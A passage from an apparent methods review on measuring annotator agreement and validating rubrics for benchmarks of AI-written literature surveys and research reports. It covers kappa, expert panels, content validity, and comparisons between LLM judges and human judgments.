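Annotators who receive the same training may learn the same mistakes. Lv and colleagues had each expert judge 20 practice pairs and admitted only those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 80% of the time. They continued to mix such pairs into the work, retrained anyone who fell below 80%, and reviewed batches in which kappa was under 0.4. These checks are sensible ways to catch people who misunderstand the task or don't read the reports, but they also mean that the experts' agreement partly reflects how well they learned the researchers' preferences. If the researchers gave too little credit to short reports, the experts might agree with each other because they had learned to do the same.

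Even after all of this training, kappa was only 0.43. The first group of instructors at Zyska and colleagues' university graded some proposals together and met weekly to discuss difficult cases, while the second watched a recording and talked with the first group. The instructors' low alpha suggests that shared instructions don't automatically produce agreement.

Annotators can also agree because they start from the same description of a text. In the January version of *DeepSurvey-Bench*, the three annotators had machine-made summaries as reference material. Such summaries save time, but they can anchor the ratings by pulling final scores toward the annotators' first impressions. Suppose a summary wrongly credits a battery survey with a careful comparison of recycling costs. An annotator who has read the summary may find a page that looks roughly right and give the survey a 4 for comparison.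 If all three do so, they agree perfectly on a wrong score. If they had formed their impressions separately, one of them might have noticed that the comparison was missing.

We don't know how much the summaries influenced the January kappa of 0.76. The same annotators had also judged the criteria before they scored any surveys, which may have given them a shared understanding of what the criteria meant. To test the summaries' influence, a second group could score some of the surveys without them. If the second group agreed just as well among themselves but gave different scores, the summaries probably shifted the first group's ratings.

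Other shared information can have the same effect, such as the citation counts that Su and colleagues' annotators presumably saw. Huang and colleagues took more care to keep judgments separate by hiding the other annotator's labels and the LLM judges' verdicts from each annotator.

### Disputed items and easy ones

Su and colleagues kept a survey only if both annotators called it usable. Their kappa of 0.79, based on 250 surveys, must describe the labels before any surveys were discarded, because the annotators agreed on every survey that was kept. It measures how consistent the screening was, but not whether the accepted surveys are good.

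Annotators probably disagree more often about unusual surveys than about conventional ones. One annotator might find a battery survey original because it organizes the field around failed experiments, while another finds it badly structured. Discarding disputed surveys is cautious, and losing a few mediocre ones does little harm. But if the designers discard every survey like the battery one, the reference set will contain only surveys that nobody objects to, and a system that writes something more original will have no similar reference to match.

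Discarding pairs that annotators disagree on can do more damage when researchers use the labels to test an LLM judge. In Lv and colleagues' study, experts comparing research reports were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs and split on the rest. Suppose a judge picks the majority's choice for 85% of the unanimous pairs but only 55% of the split ones. Its accuracy would be 72% on all the pairs, but 85% if the researchers discarded the split ones. A developer using the judge to compare two good systems would mostly give it difficult pairs like the split ones.

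Lv and colleagues kept pairs with a two-to-one vote. If there was no majority, they added a fourth expert, and if there still was none, they discarded the pair. Since every expert had to choose one of the two reports, three votes always produce a majority, so this rule can't have removed many pairs.

Easy items can also raise kappa. Suppose two researchers judge 100 borderline surveys, each keeping half, and agree on 70 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.40. If someone adds 50 excellent surveys that both keep and 50 product brochures that both reject, kappa rises to 0.70, although the researchers are no better at judging borderline surveys.

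Easy comparisons also raise rank correlations, which is why, in the test by Su and colleagues, Kendall's tau for structure fell from 0.81 to 0.61 and Spearman's rho from 0.88 to 0.71 without the human-written surveys.

Su and colleagues consider the lower figures strong too, since the best metrics for summaries often reach a rho of 0.5 to 0.7. That seems fair, especially because the three systems tested all ran on the same language model and may have been unusually hard to tell apart.

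The August version of *DeepSurvey-Bench* used GPT-4o to remove papers that weren't literature reviews before students scored the rest, so the alpha of 0.84 doesn't come from agreement on the most obvious easy cases.

### When disagreement is information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between annotators as a fault in the labels. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, studied ratings of automatically generated questions and concluded that annotators differ partly for reasons that can't be eliminated. They warn that an unchecked effort to reduce disagreement could reward generated text that is less like what people write. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat variation between annotators as noise, when it can also come from real differences of opinion or from a question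 with several plausible answers.

A disagreement between scores can be misleading, as one proposal in *Exposía* shows. The student had described broad goals for using AI in cancer research but hadn't stated a research question. On the criterion for a clear question, one instructor gave the draft 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0. An agreement coefficient counts this as a disagreement, but both instructors had noticed the missing question and differed only on how serious the omission was. The student could use either instructor's comment to improve the proposal, and the final version earned both points.

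The same draft also shows why a single correct score can be a poor standard for an LLM judge. GPT-5.2 gave it 0 points, Claude Opus gave it 1, and Llama 3.3 gave it 2 on the grounds that the question was clear. The first two scores each match one instructor's, while Llama missed the fault that both instructors had seen. If the researchers had chosen 1 as the correct score, GPT-5.2 and Llama would have appeared equally wrong.

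Zyska and colleagues therefore compare distributions of scores. For each criterion, they group the texts by median human score and measure how much the model's distribution differs from the instructors' in each group. A model does well if it gives the same range of scores as people, in about the same proportions. They also report weighted agreement, but caution that uncertain human labels can make a model appear to match the majority as well as people match each other. The program that marks every survey "keep" is an extreme example.

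However, disagreement can also come from ordinary error. An annotator may be tired, skip a section or misread the instructions, and nobody should preserve such mistakes as valid opinions. But three votes per item are often too few to distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

The preferences that Lv and colleagues collected illustrate this. They treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. Whether this is right depends on why the experts disagreed. Consider two extreme explanations:

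| | Many pairs are toss-ups | Experts make occasional mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Everyone agrees on 43% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest | Every pair has a better report, and each expert picks it 83% of the time |
| Agreement between two experts | About 71% | About 72% |
| Three experts unanimous | About 57% | About 58% |
| Highest accuracy a model could expect | About 71% | About 92% |

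Both explanations fit the published figures almost equally well. If many pairs are toss-ups, the model is already close to the limit. If the experts made occasional mistakes, a better model could be right about far more pairs, because a majority of three is more reliable than a single expert. Both probably contribute, since the reports were close in quality and the experts were reading long texts. Having five experts judge each pair would help to distinguish the explanations, because they would be unanimous on about 46% of the pairs if many are toss-ups and on about 39% if the disagreements are mistakes.

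How much disagreement matters also depends on what the scores are for. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MVSS*, had three LLM judges score surveys from eight systems, including their own. GPT-4o gave the system InteractiveSurvey an average of 4.15 out of 5, while Gemini gave it 3.13. Yet all three judges ranked the same system first, and Kendall's tau between their rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. A developer choosing the best system could tolerate these differences, but they would be a problem for someone who accepts only surveys scoring at least 4, because the verdict on InteractiveSurvey would depend on the judge.

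### What benchmark designers should report

A single coefficient for a whole benchmark doesn't show how agreement varies between criteria. In the grading of student proposals, alpha averaged 0.20, but it ranged from 0.00 for the criteria on metadata to 0.36 for those on the schedule. A designer who had these separate figures could rewrite or drop the criteria with the lowest agreement. *DeepSurvey-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.84, which would be more useful with separate figures for its seven criteria. Annotators might agree closely about whether a survey describes datasets but much less about the quality of its critical analysis, and the benchmark's main claim is about analysis.

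Confidence intervals are just as important, particularly when most labels are the same. Lv and colleagues report an interval of 0.41 to 0.44 for their kappa, which is narrow because they had thousands of pairs. Huang and colleagues collected 3,695 judgments, but from only 12 reports, and one vague report could cause many disagreements. An interval should therefore reflect the variation between reports and not treat every judgment as independent. Zhu and colleagues did this for their pass rates by resampling whole medical questions instead of single criteria.

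Designers should also publish the labels from before they discarded or settled disagreements, ideally with an anonymous code for each annotator. Readers could use these labels to check whether high agreement comes from easy items and whether the disputed items have something in common. For yes-or-no labels from two people, even the four counts in a table like the one for the battery researchers are enough to calculate percent agreement, kappa and a rough interval.

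Finally, designers can repeat their main analysis with each annotator's labels separately. Zhu and colleagues did this, leaving their experts' disagreements unresolved, to test whether criteria that three language models had all proposed were better than criteria from a single model. One expert found 99.3% of the shared criteria and 86.8% of the others clinically relevant, and the second found 99.3% and 86.0%. Kappa for clinical relevance was only 0.48, so the experts often disagreed about which criteria were irrelevant, but both independently found a smaller share of irrelevant criteria among those that all three models had proposed.

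## How can the criteria themselves be checked?

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a criterion is the right one. If a rubric gave a survey of battery recycling one point for every ten pages, annotators would agree on the score, but it wouldn't tell them whether the survey was any good. Researchers need other evidence to justify a criterion, such as the opinions of experts who didn't write the rubric or signs that scores change with real differences in quality.

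The first version of *DeepSurvey-Bench* included a small check of its criteria. The seven criteria were based on five guides to writing literature reviews, published in journals on human resources, criminal justice, business, management and planning, so their advice might not suit computer science. Three graduate students in computer science judged whether the dimensions and scoring rules were reasonable, and reached "a high degree of consensus" that they were. The main text gives no figure for the level of agreement.

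The same students selected the reference surveys and later helped to test the LLM judge. Their approval shows that the people who had to apply the criteria found them sensible, which is useful to confirm before they read hundreds of surveys. But any blind spot they shared with the researchers who wrote the criteria would have affected all three steps.

"Reasonable" is also a weak standard. Someone can find a criterion reasonable without thinking it essential, and can approve all seven without noticing that one is missing. For example, none of the seven addresses whether the survey's claims are true, although the benchmark checks citations separately. The benchmark also includes surveys from physics and astronomy, and a theoretical physicist might not see why a good survey has to describe datasets.

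### Asking a panel of experts

Other fields have more systematic ways of consulting experts. One is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and an organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

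An organizer could develop a rubric for surveys of battery research by first asking researchers in the field what makes a survey valuable. In a second round, the researchers would rate the combined list of qualities, and in a third they would read each other's reasons and reconsider their ratings. The open first round lets experts name criteria that the designers overlooked, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by answering first. But repeated summaries of the responses push people towards the majority view, so the final ratings can show more agreement than the experts originally had. Publishing the ratings from before the first summary would let readers see the difference.

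Once there is a list of candidate criteria, a panel can vote on each one. Charles Lawshe proposed a simple measure for this in 1975, the content validity ratio:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the criterion essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose ten battery researchers vote on three criteria:

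| Criterion | "Essential" votes | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compares recycling methods | 9 | 0.8 |
| Describes the field's datasets | 5 | 0 |
| Includes a timeline | 2 | −0.6 |

The designers would keep the first criterion, drop the timeline, and probably ask the researchers why they disagreed about datasets.

Three experts are too few for this. If each of them called a criterion "essential" at random half the time, all three would do so one time in eight. With seven criteria, at least one would get a perfect ratio by luck 61% of the time. The chance of a unanimous "essential" for any one criterion falls to one in 32 with five experts and about one in 1,000 with ten.

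A larger panel is less effective at catching bad criteria if its experts are too agreeable, and many experts are inclined to approve what a colleague shows them. If each approved nine out of ten criteria regardless of quality, a panel of three would unanimously approve a bad criterion 73% of the time, and a panel of ten would still do so 35% of the time.

Richard Rovinelli and Ronald Hambleton developed another measure in the 1970s, item-objective congruence, to check whether exam questions tested what they were supposed to test. Experts rate each item against every objective, not only the intended one. They give 1 if the item clearly measures the objective, 0 if they are unsure, and −1 if it clearly doesn't. The index then works out as:

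congruence = (average rating for the intended objective − average rating for the other objectives) ÷ 2

It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three experts rated two of the *DeepSurvey-Bench* criteria against its three dimensions of academic value:

| Criterion | Intended dimension | Rating for that dimension | Rating for the other two | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and metrics | Informational value | 1.00 | −0.83 | 0.92 |
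| Critical analysis | Scholarly communication value | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

In this invented example, the experts all think that critical analysis belongs to scholarly communication, but most think it also measures research guidance, because explaining a method's limits often reveals what to study next. The criterion could still be excellent, but scores for the two dimensions would overlap, so it would be hard to interpret a finding that a system is good at one and bad at the other.

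Neither measure can reveal a missing criterion, because the experts only judge items already on the list. This is a good reason to start with an open round.

### A fuller check for clinical summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) checks its criteria much more thoroughly than *DeepSurvey-Bench* does. Researchers, mostly at the University of Wisconsin, developed the PDSQI-9, a set of nine criteria for machine-written summaries of patients' medical notes. They started from the PDQI-9, an older instrument for notes that doctors write.

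Their panel had nine members: three physicians, two software developers, two data scientists, a specialist in quality improvement and a computational linguist. It worked in three rounds, a process the researchers call "semi-Delphi". In the first round, the panel reviewed the literature and listed what a good summary needs and where language models tend to fail. It removed two of the old criteria, "up-to-date" and "consistent", because revised versions of other criteria covered them, and added criteria for stigmatizing language and for citations to the original notes. In the second round, it wrote definitions and scoring instructions. In the third, three physicians tested the instrument, and the panel revised it until all three agreed on the wording.

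These three testers were the panel's own physicians, and they later trained the people who did the rating, so the process was not fully independent. But the seven physicians who rated the summaries had no listed role in writing the criteria. They completed 779 evaluations from a set of 200 summaries, and the researchers ran several tests on the scores:

| What the researchers wanted to know | Result |
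|---|---|
| Do physicians give similar scores? | Intraclass correlation of 0.867 |
| Do the scores for different criteria rise and fall together? | Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 |
| How many distinct qualities do the scores reflect? | Four, accounting for 58% of the variation |
| Do scores fall when the notes are longer and harder to summarize? | Correlations of −0.31 for "thorough", −0.20 for "succinct" and −0.19 for "organized" |
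| Do the scores separate very good summaries from very bad ones? | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The first figure describes the average of several physicians' scores, so a single physician's scores would be less consistent. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely scores on the items in a test vary together. A high value is only limited reassurance, because the scores would also vary together if each physician let a general impression of a summary influence every criterion.

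The third result gives some evidence that the physicians did more than that, since the researchers could distinguish four qualities in the scores: organization, clarity, accuracy and usefulness. But nine separate scores still suggest more detail than the data support.

The last test was easy to pass. The good summaries came from GPT-4o with normal instructions, while the bad ones came from two weaker models told to make mistakes, such as omitting or inventing information. The two sets probably differed in almost every way, so a score for fluency alone might have separated them. The test therefore can't show that the "accurate" criterion would catch one false statement in an otherwise good summary.

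A criterion that passed its validation can also fail in a new setting. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, used the older PDQI-9 but dropped two of its nine criteria. The researchers couldn't score "up-to-date" because they had no access to patients' other recent notes. They dropped "useful", defined as the note being "extremely relevant", because it was unclear how to apply that definition. The PDSQI-9 still has a "useful" criterion whose definition depends on relevance. Researchers who adopt someone else's rubric should therefore try it on a few of their own texts first.

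### Letting experts choose between rubrics

Panels usually judge one rubric, and an agreeable panel may approve it. Experts can instead compare several rubrics and pick the best. Guo and colleagues used this approach for SurveyLens, which has separate rubrics for ten disciplines. They had found that these disciplines write surveys very differently. Physics surveys in their collection contain 411 equations on average, and sociology surveys contain 26. They therefore had a language model adapt general criteria to each discipline, using human-written surveys from that discipline.

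To check the results, Guo and colleagues recruited 23 researchers from nine disciplines other than computer science, all with a doctorate or working towards one. For each criterion, the researchers saw a version for their own field, a version for another field and a generic version, in random order and without labels. They chose the version that fit best:

| Part of the survey | Own field | Another field | Generic | Judgments |
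|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 69 |
| Content | 88.6% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 114 |
| References | 71.0% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 69 |
| All | 85.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 252 |

Random choices would have selected each version about a third of the time. The lower figure for references is plausible, since fields differ less in what counts as a good citation than in how they organize a survey.

The result shows that the rubrics contain things specialists recognize as typical of their field, but it is weaker evidence that these are the right things to measure. Experts had to pick the rubric that best matched their discipline, and a physicist could probably spot the one that mentions derivations without considering whether derivations make a survey good. Even the best of the three rubrics may be poor.

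The experts chose a rubric from the wrong field six times as often as a generic one. They may have been drawn to detailed criteria in general, since a generic rubric should have been the safer second choice if they had cared only about fit. But a rubric for a neighboring field could also fit quite well. The evidence is also weaker than 252 independent judgments would be, because each expert made about eleven of them, and biology, physics and psychology had one expert each.

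Guo and colleagues also tested whether scores from the rubrics matched experts' preferences between generated surveys. Seven computer science researchers compared surveys in pairs, and their choices produced a ranking of the systems. These are the rank correlations between that ranking and the LLM judge's scores:

| Instructions for the LLM judge | Outline | Content | References |
|---|---|---|---|
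| No criteria, one overall judgment | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| General criteria | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Rubric for computer science, weighted | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Using criteria clearly helped with outlines and references, but adapting them to the field made little difference. Scores for content were nearly unrelated to the researchers' preferences, and the judge agreed with the researchers only 50.6% of the time when comparing the content of two surveys. Field-specific rubrics might help more in other fields, because most general criteria come from work on computer science surveys. Guo and colleagues tested only the final version of the rubrics in those other fields, where it did well on outlines, with a correlation of 0.90 across nine disciplines.

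They argue that content is hard for anyone to judge and that the rubric isn't at fault. Experts' preferences about content often matched their preferences about outlines, so headings may have influenced how they judged content. A second LLM judge also disagreed with the first mostly about content, but both used the same rubric, and vague content criteria would also make them disagree. The better evidence for their view is that the judge did even worse on content without any criteria. The content rubric could still be at fault, because experts' approval of a rubric for their field doesn't show that it measures what they value when they read.

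### Keeping, revising or removing criteria

Reviewing each criterion separately shows which ones need work, unlike choosing a whole rubric. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, describe such a review of the 1,099 criteria in their benchmark for research reports, which has about 27 criteria for each of its 40 tasks. Language models drafted the criteria, mostly from existing benchmarks. Three people then independently marked each draft as "retain", "revise" or "remove". They looked for criteria that were irrelevant, unclear, redundant or hard to score, and for ones that would penalize a valid approach to the research.

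All three reviewers chose the same action for 93.0% of the draft criteria, and two of the three agreed on another 6.5%. When all three disagreed (0.5%), the team revised the criterion. The option to revise is useful because many faulty criteria have a sensible purpose but a bad definition. Reviewers could also add criteria, which a vote on a fixed list doesn't allow.

The 93.0% agreement rate doesn't show how many drafts the reviewers kept. If they kept nearly all of them, high agreement would be almost automatic. All three reviewers worked on the project as part of their regular jobs, so they probably understood the benchmark's aims better than outsiders would but had less reason to question those aims.

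### What a rubric does to agreement

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a rubric changes people's judgments. Three trained annotators compared 200 pairs of research reports for logical quality, using three kinds of instructions. One was a general rubric that defined eight qualities, such as whether a report contradicts itself or gives enough evidence. For another, Claude 4.5 Sonnet read both reports and turned each quality into a specific question, with hints about where to look and examples of good and bad answers.

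| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General rubric | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Rubric written for each pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

The general rubric brought most of the improvement. Kappa rose more steeply than percent agreement, which implies that annotators with a rubric divided their answers more evenly among the first report, the second report and "tie". Even with the specific questions, kappa for internal consistency was only 0.42, perhaps because annotators have to compare statements from distant parts of a long report.

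This is good evidence that a rubric helps people apply the same standard, but not that the standard is right. Like the machine-made summaries in the first *DeepSurvey-Bench*, the rubrics for individual pairs could have led all three annotators to the same mistake. Before using each question, the annotators checked that it was clear and matched the quality it was meant to assess, and they flagged bad ones for replacement, but a question that passes these checks can still direct annotators' attention to the wrong things.

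LLM judges also agreed most with the human labels when they had the rubrics written for each pair. But people and judges had followed the same guidelines, as in Yan and colleagues' test of SurveyForge, so this result was likely whether or not the rubrics were good.

### Automated checks of a rubric

Expert panels are expensive, particularly for a benchmark with more than a thousand criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn the older panel methods into a program that examines a rubric before anyone uses it. They first had experts criticize 85 existing rubrics, and sorted the problems into nine types. These are what they might look like in a rubric for the battery survey:

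| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The analysis is deep", with no description of what counts as deep |
| No way to verify | "All cost figures are correct", with no source to check them against |
| Several requirements in one | "Clear, complete and well cited" as a single pass-or-fail item |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about comparing methods |
| Too rigid | The survey must present costs in a bar chart |
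| Redundant | Separate points for "clear writing" and "easy to read" |
| Easy to game | A point for each research direction, relevant or not |
| Wrong objective | Points for advice on driving electric cars |
| Bad weighting | Headings count for more than analysis |

For each task, the program has GPT-5.5 invent five experts, each with a one-line profile, instead of consulting real ones. Those for a review of emergency heart care include an interventional cardiologist and a paramedic who checks the quality of cardiac care. The model then votes on each criterion in the role of each expert, and the program calculates Lawshe's ratio from the votes. In the same roles, the model also proposes objectives for the task and rates every criterion against them from 0 to 3, a version of item-objective congruence.

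To test whether these ratings are meaningful, Aich and colleagues plant twelve extra criteria for each task. Three are suitable, three belong to a neighboring subject, three are generic and three are unrelated. For the battery survey, one of each kind might be "explains why cost estimates disagree", "compares how far electric cars can drive", "is well written" and "records the patient's allergies". The rubric's own criteria should score clearly higher than the generic ones and those from the neighboring subject. If "is well written" scores just as high, the panel's approval is weak evidence that the rubric suits the task.

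This check would work equally well with people. *DeepSurvey-Bench* could have mixed three unsuitable criteria with its seven. The students' consensus would have been much more convincing if they had rejected those three, and worth very little if they had found them reasonable too.

Aich and colleagues also tested the program on rubrics with known faults. They took 60 human-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line work, and produced 720 damaged versions. Each of eight faults changed the program's 17 measurements in a different way, and a simple classifier identified the fault from these changes 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

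The comparison favors the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original. Claude was given only one rubric at a time and also had to recognize the undamaged ones, which it did only 18% of the time. A designer with a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the classifier would probably do worse than 75%.

Merging two criteria into one makes a rubric worse by making it harder to give partial credit, but it raised one of the measurements, the rubric's average relevance, because the merged criterion touches on more of the task. A designer who tried to raise average relevance would therefore end up with fewer, vaguer criteria.

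Ten of the 48 rubrics for which the panel's votes produced a ranking tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential. A serious failure can also have little effect on the score. In the average rubric, an answer could fail one essential criterion and keep 95% of the points, though this is partly arithmetic, since failing one of twenty equally weighted criteria has the same effect.

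The ten rubrics may not be backwards, because the simulated panel that judged them could be wrong. Human experts wrote the rubrics, so GPT-5.5 could just as well have misjudged what matters in those jobs. Its five simulated experts are also much less independent than five people, because they share the same training and will often make the same mistake. Aich and colleagues repeated their main results with other models, which makes an error specific to GPT-5.5 less likely but doesn't rule out a misunderstanding that language models share. Asking five real specialists about each of the ten rubrics would be a small job and would show how far designers can trust the simulated panel.

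For now, the program seems most useful for finding criteria that a person should review. A reviewer can quickly confirm that two criteria are redundant or that "deep" has no definition, but deciding what a battery survey should contain still requires someone who knows the field.

### Changing a text to test its score

Researchers can also test criteria by altering a text and scoring it again. If someone deletes the pages of the battery survey that compare recycling costs, the score for comparison should fall and the score for fluency should stay about the same. If the comparison score doesn't fall, either the criterion doesn't capture comparison or the judge can't apply it. If every score falls, the criteria probably reflect one general impression.

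Wu and colleagues ran a related test for *CompareDR*. They took one report for each of their 40 tasks and planned three revisions of it, one better, one worse and one different but equally good. The plans mostly changed the analysis and presentation and kept the facts. An AI system carried them out, and people confirmed that the revisions had turned out as planned. Wu and colleagues then checked whether scores moved in the right direction under two methods that covered the same criteria. One scored each report separately, while the other also compared reports directly:

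| Revision | Correct with direct comparisons | Correct with separate scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

When the judge scored each report separately, it missed most of the improvements. With the same criteria, it detected far more of them when it could compare reports, so a score that stays the same after a revision doesn't prove that the criterion is bad. But even the better method missed more than half of the deliberate damage. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Wu and colleagues used the same revisions to decide how large a score change had to be to count.

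LLM judges can also miss logical faults. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao and colleagues inserted such faults into reports and counted how often the judges preferred the damaged version. OpenAI's o3 did so relatively often when the fault was a missing link between the evidence and the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models fill in the missing step and so fail to detect the gap. Several judges also preferred longer reports with the same logical content.

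Having people score the altered texts too would help locate the problem. If annotators using the rubric notice the missing link and the LLM judge doesn't, the judge needs replacing. If the annotators don't notice it either, the criterion probably needs a clearer definition.

Comparing *DeepSurvey-Bench* with WeaveEval would be a further test. Two measures of the same quality should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

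### Do high scores mean more useful surveys?

All of these tests bear on construct validity, which means validity when the quality being measured is abstract. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine how language model benchmarks handle construct validity. It notes that a high score on an "intelligence" benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. The review calls for better reporting and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

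"Academic value" is abstract in the same way. If the *DeepSurvey-Bench* criteria capture it, surveys with high scores should be more useful to researchers than surveys with low ones. The experiment in which a coding agent worked with different surveys was a step towards testing this, but it used too few surveys to be conclusive.

In a larger test with human readers, researchers could choose 20 topics and find a high-scoring and a low-scoring survey of similar length on each. They would give doctoral students who are new to a topic one of its two surveys at random. After a few hours of reading, the students would explain where the main studies disagree and propose an experiment. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which survey each student had read.

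The same data could show which criteria predict the grades. Suppose students who read surveys with high scores for comparison wrote much better answers, while scores for future work were unrelated to how well students answered. The designers would have good reason to give comparison more weight and to rewrite or drop the criterion for future work, even if every annotator agreed on how to score it.

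## Can expert reviews or direct comparisons replace a reference text?

Benchmark designers who distrust reference texts can instead collect expert reviews written for journals, ask experts which of two surveys is better, derive criteria from many expert-written reports, or check whether a survey answers a reader's questions. None of these methods treats a single human text as the right answer, although most still depend on human texts.

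### Learning from peer reviews

Peer reviewers judge human-written surveys in detail, and some journals and conferences publish their reports. For SurveyReview, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,630 such reports on 675 surveys. Annotators turned the comments in each report into scores of −2, −1, +1 or +2 for readability, structure, comprehensiveness and criticalness (depth of analysis). If a reviewer complained that the battery survey reads like a catalog, the annotators might record −1 for criticalness and copy out the complaint as the reason. They didn't score any criterion that the report didn't mention.

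An automatic evaluator then reads the survey without the report and tries to predict the scores. Zhang and colleagues measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. The error was 2.28 for GPT-5.2 and 1.38 for their own evaluator, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B they trained on three-quarters of the reports.

This looks like a large improvement, but 71% of the scores are negative and 66% are exactly −1. A program could therefore get a low error without reading anything:

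| Evaluator | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 3.21 | 1.51 |
| A program that always answers +1 | 3.10 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.28 | 1.15 |
| A program that always answers −1 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 1.38 | 0.69 |

Before training, Qwen3-32B had about the same error as a program that praises everything. Its error after training was about the same as that of a program that criticizes everything, so training may mainly have taught it that reviewers tend to be critical. The figures for the two simple programs come from the distribution of scores in the whole dataset, so they may be slightly off for the test set.

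The results for single criteria fit this explanation. The trained evaluator reduced GPT-5.2's error most on structure (from 2.98 to 1.29), where reviewers were most negative, and least on criticalness (from 1.97 to 1.52), where they were least negative. The reasons it gave also matched the reviewers' reasons no better than before, at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't proof, because a model can reach the same error in different ways. A correlation between predicted and actual scores would be more informative, since a program that gives every survey the same score can't have one.

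Reviewers look for things the authors should fix, so the negative scores don't necessarily mean that the surveys were bad. A reviewer who finds the structure sensible may not mention it, which leaves no score for structure from that reviewer. The data therefore describe complaints better than overall quality.

### How often do experts agree about research?

Zhang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, with values from 0.63 for structure to 0.79 for criticalness. This measures whether two annotators coded the same review in the same way, not whether the reviewers agreed with each other. If one reviewer calls the battery survey shallow and another calls it insightful, two annotators who both code the first review as −1 and the second as +1 agree perfectly.

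The dataset has more than two reports per survey on average, so Zhang and colleagues could have measured agreement between reviewers, but they don't report it. Agreement limits how well any evaluator can do, because an evaluator that reads only the survey has to make the same prediction for both reviewers. If one gave −1 and the other +1, the average squared error is at least 2 whichever of the four scores it picks. If this happened for a third of the surveys, even the best possible evaluator would have an average squared error of at least 0.67.

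Expert reviewers can disagree a lot about which text is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

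Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgment, agreement was 68% after discussion and 59% before it, but with only 65 and 76 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues also analyzed recordings of the discussions. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. More careful reading wouldn't remove most of these disagreements.

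Journal reviewers may agree more than this. One model wrote all the proposals, so they probably varied less in quality than papers by different people. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, which a reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong considered too little to form a considered opinion, even counting the discussion time. Still, a survey's suggestions for future work are short research proposals, and these results suggest that a single expert's score is weak evidence of their value.

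Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from these judgments by keeping 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a 1-to-5 scale. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models they tested scored within that range.

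Models were less accurate when they saw the question a proposal was meant to answer, because they gave too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

### Comparing drafts side by side

Experts may find it easier to judge finished surveys than plans for research. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts in random order and decided which was better on five criteria. They could also call a tie or reject both drafts. The option to reject both helps because the better of two drafts may still be poor.

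An expert can notice what a text leaves out without consulting a reference. One expert compared two machine-written drafts on the brain's dopamine system and marked one down for coverage because it didn't explain that no unified account of the system exists. A word-overlap metric could have penalized this omission only if the reference had included that point.

The experts made about 3,000 judgments. AI systems won 208 of the 904 matches against human drafts that had a clear winner for overall usefulness, or 23%. Zhao and colleagues also turned the results into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. GPT-5.2, which had web search, was the best AI system overall:

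| Criterion | Human lead over GPT-5.2, in rating points | Agreement between experts | Agreement between two LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 155 | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 29 | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 180 | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 86% | 75% |

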